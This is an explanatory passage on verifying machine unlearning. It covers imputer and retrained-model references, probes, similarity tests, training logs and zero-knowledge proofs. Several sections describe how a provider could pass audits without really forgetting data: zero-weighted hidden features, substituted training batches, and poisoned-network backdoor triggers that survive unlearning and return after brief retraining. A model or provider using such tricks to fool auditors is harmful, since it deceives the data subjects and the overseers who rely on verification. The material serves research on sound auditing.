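In US copyright law, creating a similar work independently is not infringement. Bogen and colleagues call it "tempting but incorrect" to argue that an AI company can prove independent creation by retraining its model without an artist's picture and showing that the new model still produces something similar. Other copies of the picture, or works derived from it, may remain in the training data. A change in the output would not prove that the picture was the cause either, because training is random.

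They illustrate the problem with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but they include people's own photographs that show him, for instance from visits to Disney World. The model can still draw something that resembles him because of these photographs, which play the same role as the twin's record.

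A better test of independent creation would use a model trained without the picture or anything derived from it. Such a model is close to an imputer, since its output shows what one could draw from general knowledge of mice and cartoons. But the test would not settle whether an output infringes copyright. The law protects a work's expression but not its ideas, and it allows some copying, such as in parodies. Courts have no simple formula for deciding when two works are too similar.

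#### Bad data

People who remove harmful or mistaken records want the model to stop behaving in a certain way. An imputer is an unsuitable standard if the same mistake is common in the population's records. For example, if doctors have long overlooked heart failure in women, an imputer that learns from medical records will overlook it too, and a model could match that imputer perfectly and still repeat the bias. A retrained model has the same weakness as a standard if a clinic removes only some of the biased records.

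When the list of harmful records is complete, the retrained model is a good reference because it never learned the harmful behaviour. But matching it is difficult. *Position* cites tests in which the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned records, designed to corrupt the model, and existing unlearning procedures often failed to remove their effects.

Often nobody has a complete list of the unwanted examples. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, therefore ask how many examples of an unwanted kind one has to delete before a model trained on the rest loses the pattern. In an image dataset, they had to delete 80 per cent of the cat pictures at random to halve a classifier's accuracy on cats, but only 50 per cent when they chose the pictures by their difference from the data to be kept. To halve a spam filter's recall (the share of spam it catches), they had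 to delete 90 per cent of the spam at random or 75 per cent by selection.

Their reference is a pair of distributions, with $p_1$ for the unwanted data and $p_2$ for the data to be kept. The edited data $p$ should be far from $p_1$ and close to $p_2$, measured by the KL divergence. For bell curves with the same spread, they worked out the trade-off exactly. Let $K$ be the divergence between $p_1$ and $p_2$. To put the edited data at a divergence $\alpha \ge K$ from the unwanted data, one has to accept a divergence from the wanted data of at least

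$$\left(\sqrt{\alpha} - \sqrt{K}\right)^2.$$

At $\alpha = K$ the cost is zero, because the edited data can match the wanted data exactly. At $\alpha = 4K$ the cost is $K$, so the edited data are as far from the wanted data as the unwanted data were.

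## What can be verified about forgotten data

Suppose the clinic says it has removed a patient's record from its model. The patient cannot watch the training, so a verifier acting for her has to judge the claim from whatever evidence the clinic provides. Xue and colleagues warn that a company could run several tests and show only the ones its model passes. They cite research in which the same model passed one test of unlearning and failed another.

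### What the no-free-lunch theorem means for a verifier

A verifier might accept a model only if it predicts forgotten values no better than an imputer does. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that this test can reject a model honestly retrained without the forgotten data. Bob's hospital fails the test even after deleting his record, because the new count of cancer patients still reveals his value.

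A more lenient threshold does not help. With ten equally likely values, the largest possible imputer gap is 3.32 bits, and honest retraining reaches it in Bob's case. A test that accepted this gap would also accept a model that stored his record in full.

A pass is just as hard to interpret, because a hospital that passes under one assumed distribution may fail under another. Suppose the hospital publishes the figure 30,004. It passes if Bob's record is independent of everyone else's, since the figure then reveals almost nothing about him. But if the number of cancer patients depends on Bob's value, the same figure reveals that his value is 3, and the hospital fails.

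The verifier may be unable to tell which distribution is real. An imputer fitted to a sample of other people's records shows how diagnoses depend on age and complaints, but not how one person's value depends on the records of particular others, such as a twin. A verifier could discover that Bob's value is tied to the number of cancer patients only by seeing many databases in which his value varied, and the hospital has only one.

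The theorem limits tests of prediction, but it does not prevent a verifier from finding out whether the hospital retrained. That is difficult for other reasons, which would remain even if all records were independent and everyone knew the distribution.

### Outputs do not show what a model stores

The last hidden layer of a neural network turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers, its features $h(x)$. A read-out then multiplies the features by weights $V$ and adds constants $b$ to produce a score for each diagnosis. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that no test of these scores can show that information has been removed from the hidden layers.

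Their proof pads one model with the features of another. Let $g$ be any model, with features $h_g$, and let $h_f$ be the features of the original model. The padded model has both sets of features, but gives the original model's features a weight of zero:

$$\tilde{g}(x) = \begin{bmatrix} V_g & 0 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} h_g(x) \\ h_f(x) \end{bmatrix} + b_g = g(x).$$

The padded model gives the same outputs as $g$ for every input, so it gets the same score as $g$ in any accuracy test, membership attack on its outputs or comparison with a retrained model's outputs. If $g$ is itself a retrained model, the padded model passes all these tests perfectly. But someone who can read its last hidden layer can recover everything they could have recovered from the original model's last hidden layer.

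The proof works only if the model could use extra features that the verifier doesn't know about. If the verifier already knows which features the model uses, its outputs can be enough for verification. For example, in a ridge regression with $d$ known features, the outputs for $d$ linearly independent inputs determine all the weights.

An acquaintance who can only ask the padded model for diagnoses learns exactly what they would have learned from $g$, so both models have the same imputer gap and retraining gap. But the hidden copy of the features becomes a danger if somebody obtains the weights or if further training changes the zeros.

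A much simpler edit has a similar effect when a whole class must be forgotten. If every heart failure patient asked to be forgotten, the clinic could delete the model's output for heart failure. The model would then never give that diagnosis, and its accuracy on the other patients could not fall, but its hidden layers would be unchanged.

### Comparing hidden layers with retrained models

To look inside a model, Bhattacharjee and colleagues use probes, which are small linear models that try to read a property of the input from the activity in one layer. They made a network that recognises handwritten digits forget the digit 3, using 14 different procedures, and trained five more networks without any 3s. A probe can partly pick out 3s even in those five networks, because a 3 resembles other digits. The right target for a probe is therefore its score on retrained models, not zero. For a model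 $f$ and a layer $\ell$, they define

$$\mathrm{ProbeGap}_{\ell}(f) = \left| s_{\ell}(f) - \bar{s}_{\ell} \right|,$$

where $s_{\ell}(f)$ is the probe's score on the model and $\bar{s}_{\ell}$ is its average score on the retrained models. They report this gap together with the range of the retrained models' scores. A score above the range suggests that the procedure hid the information, and one below it suggests over-erasure.

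Almost every procedure brought accuracy on 3s down to 0.6 per cent or less, so accuracy could not distinguish the procedures, but the probes could. Deleting the output for 3 left every probe's score unchanged. A new read-out could relearn the digit better from networks treated with gradient-based procedures than from retrained networks. Procedures that removed selected directions from a layer's activity removed too much, and scores fell below the retrained range. None of the approximate procedures stayed within that range on every probe.

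One of these edits shows why a verifier has to check every layer. A probe explained only 1.4 per cent of the variation between forgotten and other images in the edited layer, but 46 per cent one layer later. Even a good result in every layer applies only to the kind of probe the verifier used.

The backdoor experiment shows that a model can pass an output test and still retain the trigger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues edited one layer of each poisoned network, either the last or a middle one, whichever did better on validation data. The three triggers then worked between 1.5 and 7.8 per cent of the time. Where the last layer had been edited, earlier layers still carried the trigger, and a single training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images restored the success rate to between 76 and 100 per cent. In a network that had never contained the trigger, it worked only 1 to 2 per cent of the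 time after the same step.

Yong and colleagues compared hidden layers with those of their ten retrained models directly, without probes. They used a similarity score that is 1 when two models arrange the same images in the same way. Three procedures brought accuracy on the forgotten class to zero and kept it above 97 per cent on the other classes. On the forgotten images, their similarity to the retrained models was:

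| Model | Average similarity to the retrained models |
|---|---|
| Another retrained model | 0.80 |
| Original model | 0.58 |
| Unlearned with SSD | 0.60 |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0.52 |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0.09 |

By this measure, two of the three procedures took the model farther from retraining than it had been at the start.

To allow for chance, Yong and colleagues resampled their ten retrained models 10,000 times and computed a new reference range each time. If a model falls outside the range in at least 95 per cent of the resamples, they conclude that it is inconsistent with retraining. If it falls outside in at most 5 per cent, they conclude only that they found no sign of a problem, because the model may differ from a retrained model in ways their measure does not detect.

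### Looking for change instead of a match

Training ten reference models is often too expensive. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, found that a provider could satisfy checks on outputs without any internal change, and they designed a verifier that looks inside the model but needs no retraining. It runs both the original and the unlearned model on the forgotten records and makes four measurements for each record:

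- whether different units in the network become active
- how far the record's features have moved
- whether its nearest neighbours among a set of reference records have changed
- whether it has become less similar to records of its own kind.

The verifier makes the same measurements on an equal number of retained records and subtracts their averages, so that any general drift of the model cancels out. It then shuffles the labels "forgotten" and "retained" many times to find how large a difference chance alone would produce. It accepts the deletion if the second largest of the four standardised differences exceeds this level, which means at least two of them must exceed it.

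On image classifiers, the verifier recognised genuine unlearning with an average accuracy of 98.9 per cent when a whole class was removed and 94.9 per cent when a tenth of the training images were removed. It also rejected most changes that were not unlearning. When Zhou and colleagues trained the model further on the images it was supposed to forget, the verifier was right 96.8 per cent of the time for classes and 92.9 per cent for individual images.

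These figures measure whether unlearning took place, not whether it was complete. When the provider removed only three quarters of the requested images, the verifier still accepted the result 65 per cent of the time. It also accepted 98 to 99 per cent of class deletions by SCRUB, SSD and Amnesiac on CIFAR-10. Yong and colleagues found the same three procedures far from retraining on that dataset. The two results are compatible because Zhou and colleagues use the original model and matched retained records as their reference. Their verifier detects a change specific to the forgotten records, but does not show whether retraining would have made the same change.

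Checking whether the model changed also works better for some deletion requests than for others. Retraining without one typical case of heart failure would hardly alter the model, so a clinic that honored the request might have no change to show.

### The same model can come from different data

A verifier who can inspect every weight of a model still cannot be sure which records it was trained on. An average stay of five days at a clinic could come from two patients who stayed two and eight days, or from two who stayed four and six. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that different datasets can similarly produce the same neural network.

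Networks usually learn in small steps, each based on a random batch of records. With weights $w_i$, a batch of $b$ records and a learning rate $\eta$, the next weights are

$$w_{i+1} = w_i - \frac{\eta}{b} \sum_{j=1}^{b} \nabla L(w_i, x_j),$$

where $\nabla L(w_i, x_j)$ is the direction in which the weights would have to move to increase the error on record $x_j$ fastest. Only the average over the batch affects the result, and two different batches can have almost the same average.

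A verifier might therefore ask the clinic for a log of its training, with the weights before and after each step and the batch it used. The verifier can repeat each step and check that the result lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the recorded weights, which allows for differences in how computers round. Jia and others had earlier designed such logs to show who trained a model. A thief who has stolen only the finished model would have to invent the whole log, which is hard. But a clinic that wants to avoid unlearning already has a genuine log. It can keep the same final model and replace only the batches that contain the patient's record with others that lead to nearly the same weights, so that her record no longer appears in the log.

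Large batches make this easier. If $\sigma^2$ is the total variance of the update from a single record, the chance that a batch's average update lies farther than $\varepsilon$ from the overall mean is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With large enough batches, nearly all updates are so close to the mean that one batch can replace another. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small network for handwritten digits, using batches of 1,000 images. They could replace a batch and still reproduce the recorded weights to within about $10^{-6}$. When they drew the replacement batches from only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images, the error was larger but still below $10^{-4}$.

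They present these experiments as initial results. They tested individual steps from different points in training, and they acknowledge that a stricter check might catch the substitution. Their theorem is more general, but it proves only that suitable datasets exist if the trainer can choose the batch size and keep collecting data, not that a given clinic could replace a given patient's data.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning should not be defined by how close a model's weights are to those of a retrained model, because a clinic could then sometimes satisfy the definition by doing nothing. Definitions that compare distributions, such as $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning, avoid this problem because they describe the procedure rather than a single model. But a verifier who receives one model sees only one draw from the procedure's distribution. That draw can be strong statistical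 evidence of whether the model trained on a patient's record, but it is not proof. For example, if a model gives a patient's rare disease a probability of 0.80 and models retrained without her record almost never do, it probably trained on her record. For a typical patient, there may be no such evidence.

### The forget set may not determine the right answer

Many unlearning procedures use only the original model and the forget set, for instance because a clinic no longer has the retained data. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) showed that these two inputs may not determine what retraining would have produced.

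In their example, a simple learner sets a threshold halfway between the highest value labelled negative and the lowest value labelled positive. Suppose two clinics use it to diagnose a disease from a blood test with results from 0 to 20. Each clinic has three patients, and at each clinic an ill patient with a result of 1 asks to be forgotten.

| | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy patient's result | 0 | 0 |
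| Ill patients' results | 1 and 1 | 1 and 20 |
| Threshold before deletion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Threshold after retraining without one ill patient whose result is 1 | 0.5 | 10 |

The two clinics have identical original models and forget sets. A procedure that uses only these has to treat both clinics alike, although one should keep its threshold and the other should raise it to 10. If it sets both thresholds to 5.25, halfway between the two right answers, it is wrong by 4.75 in each clinic.

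Random noise does not solve the problem. Suppose that both clinics add noise to their thresholds before release, and that a retrained threshold then lies within 4 points of the right value 99 per cent of the time. The two ranges do not overlap, so in at least one clinic the unlearned threshold must miss the right range at least half the time. A retrained threshold misses it only 1 per cent of the time. If the procedure achieves $(\varepsilon, 0)$-unlearning, then

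$$0.5 \le e^{\varepsilon} \times 0.01,$$

so $\varepsilon$ is at least 3.9, compared with 0.1 in the earlier examples.

Radić and colleagues found the same obstacle in other methods. For the hard-margin support vector machine, a common linear classifier, the distance between the two correct answers has no upper limit. The obstacle can also arise in ridge regression. Suppose the model has one weight for each category of patient, and one category contains one label of $+1$ and one of $-1$. The labels cancel, so the category's weight is zero. It would also be zero with two labels of each kind. If the penalty on large weights is 1, deleting a single $+1$ moves the weight to $-1/2$ in the first case and $-1/4$ in the second.

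A ridge regression allows exact deletion if the clinic keeps the sums from which it computed the weights, because those sums contain information that the weights lack. Radić and colleagues calculated how much information a model must contain to support later deletions without such separately stored data. One of their learners returns the lowest value with a positive label. For certain datasets of $n$ records with $N$ possible values, its answer contains $\log_2(N/n)$ bits of information about the data. To allow exact deletion of up to $m$ records, where $m$ is at most $n/2$, the model must contain at least $m \log_2(N/n)$ bits. Supporting deletion can therefore require a model to contain more information about the people in its data. With 1,000 records and 1,024,000 possible values, the model needs 10 bits for ordinary use and at least 1,000 bits to allow up to 100 deletions.

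The verifier faces the same obstacle as the unlearning procedure. A threshold that is still 0.5 after the deletion is correct in the first clinic, but in the second it means that the clinic did nothing. The two models and the forget set are not enough to tell which clinic this is, so the verifier also needs the retained data or a summary of them.

### How many records a prediction test needs

Where the distribution is known and records are independent, comparing the model with an imputer is a fair test. Whether it can detect anything depends on the records. Let $p_0$ be the share of forgotten values that the imputer guesses correctly, and $p_1$ the share that an attacker guesses correctly with a model that has not forgotten. Suppose the verifier accepts a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a clinic that has properly unlearned the records, and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching one that has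 not. For large samples, the number of records needed is about

$$n = \left( \frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0} \right)^2.$$

Typical heart failure patients, whose diagnoses the imputer gets right 90 per cent of the time and the original model 93 per cent, require about 560 records. For patients with a rare disease, whom the imputer gets right 5 per cent of the time and the original model 80 per cent, a single record can be enough. The verifier asks for one diagnosis and rejects the model if it is correct. This wrongly rejects a proper deletion 5 per cent of the time and catches a failed one 80 per cent of the time. (The formula does not apply to such small samples, so the last two figures in the table come from exact probabilities.)

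| Correct without the model | Correct with the model | Average evidence per record (bits) | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 0.008 | about 560 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.80 | 7 |
| 5% | 80% | 2.75 | 1 |

The third column shows how much evidence, in bits, one record provides on average that the model has not forgotten, if it has in fact not forgotten. A typical patient's record provides so little evidence because the model and the imputer nearly always agree. For the same reason, a failure to forget her reveals little about her. An atypical patient's record is much easier to check, and she also has much more to lose if the clinic fails to remove it.

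The figure of 560 assumes the verifier knows the imputer's success rate exactly. If the verifier has to estimate it from a separate sample of similar people, each sample needs about 1,070 records. More records do not correct for a poor imputer. An imputer whose success rate is three percentage points below the best possible would produce the same difference as a model that had forgotten nothing.

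Using a retrained model as the reference requires fewer records, because the verifier can compare both models on the same patients and ignore those on whom they agree. If the original model is right and the retrained model wrong on 3 per cent of patients, and the reverse never happens, about 220 records are enough. In practice, retrained models also disagree with one another, which raises the number needed.

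In a forget set of 99 typical patients and one atypical one, failing to forget the atypical patient raises the expected success rate by only three quarters of a percentage point. The verifier can look for her among the patients whose true diagnosis the imputer gives a low probability. But a correct answer about such a patient does not always mean that the clinic failed to forget her. The imputer also gives a low probability to the true value for the patient with an identical twin, yet a retrained model may predict that value from the twin's record.

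A verifier who tests 100 atypical patients one at a time, with a 5 per cent risk of error for each, should expect the model to guess about five correctly even after a perfect deletion. The verifier therefore has to reject the model only if it guesses clearly more than five correctly. Per-record membership tests can get more information from each patient's record, because they use the model's confidence as well as whether its answer is right.

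### Evidence from the process

Instead of testing what a model does, an auditor can check how the clinic made it. Thudi and colleagues consider this the only way to verify unlearning. The clinic must use a procedure that removes a record's influence and provide evidence that it carried the procedure out. Even a mathematically certified method needs this evidence, because the certificate doesn't apply if the clinic ran a different algorithm.

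The most direct check is to retrain the model and compare the weights, which the verifier can do if the clinic hands over its code, settings, random seeds and retained data. This works best when training involves no random choices, as in the pipeline Bhattacharjee and colleagues built for exact deletion. Its first step uses features they designed before seeing any data, and all the later steps have exact formulas.

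Such a pipeline is less accurate than an ordinary network. It classified only 49 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images correctly with features designed by hand. Using features from a large pretrained network raised this to 98 per cent, but the guarantee then does not cover the people whose data trained that network.

A clinic that cannot show patients' records to a verifier can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a computation was correct without revealing the data. The clinic first publishes a cryptographic commitment, a short value that keeps its training data hidden but prevents it from changing them later undetected. It then proves that it computed the new model from those data with the forgotten record removed.

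A proof of unlearning guarantees only the statement it proves. *ZK-APEX* (2025), which concerns unlearning in models that users have adapted to their own data, points out that earlier proofs cover full retraining and require too much computation to be practical. Those proofs also don't restrict the choice of training batches. A clinic could choose retained records whose updates imitate those of the deleted record, and then truthfully prove that it never used the deleted one. The new model would still contain information from the deleted record, because the clinic's choice of batches depended on it. *zkUnlearner* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a proof designed to resist such imitation. It marks each part of the data as included or excluded, so it can cover the removal of single records, whole classes or one feature from every record.

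A verifier who recomputes the training can prevent the same trick by choosing the random seed after the clinic has fixed its data, so that the clinic cannot control which records appear together in a batch. But neither recomputation nor a proof can show that the retained data contain none of the patient's information. Her record may appear a second time under a misspelt name, or a doctor may have copied her history into a relative's notes.

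| Evidence | What it can establish | What the verifier needs | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction test | Whether the model predicts forgotten values better than an assumed population distribution allows | Outputs, the true values and population data | Imputer |
| Per-record membership test | Whether the outputs still depend on a particular record | Outputs, the record and data for training many models | Retrained models |
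| Probes and similarity scores | Whether the tested layers differ from those of retrained models | Hidden activity, the forget set and several retrained models | Retrained models |
| Internal change | Whether the model changed specifically on the forgotten records | Hidden activity of both models, with forgotten and retained records | Original model and matched retained records |
| Training log | Whether each recorded step is plausible | Saved weights, settings and training data | The training run that the log describes |
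| Recomputation | Whether the stated code and retained data produce this model | Code, seeds and retained data | Retrained model |
| Cryptographic proof | Whether the clinic carried out the stated computation on the data it had fixed | The proof and the fingerprint of the data, but not the data themselves | The procedure stated in the proof |

Evidence from the process and evidence from the model's behaviour can support different conclusions. Suppose the clinic proves that it retrained, but its model still helps an attacker guess the genetic variant of the patient with a twin. The twin's record explains this, so retraining again would not help. Suppose instead that the model still gives the atypical patient's rare disease a probability of 0.80, although the probability predicted from the population and the known retained records is only 0.05. The verifier then has good reason to search the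 retained data for another copy of her record and to check whether the proof covers the model the clinic actually uses.
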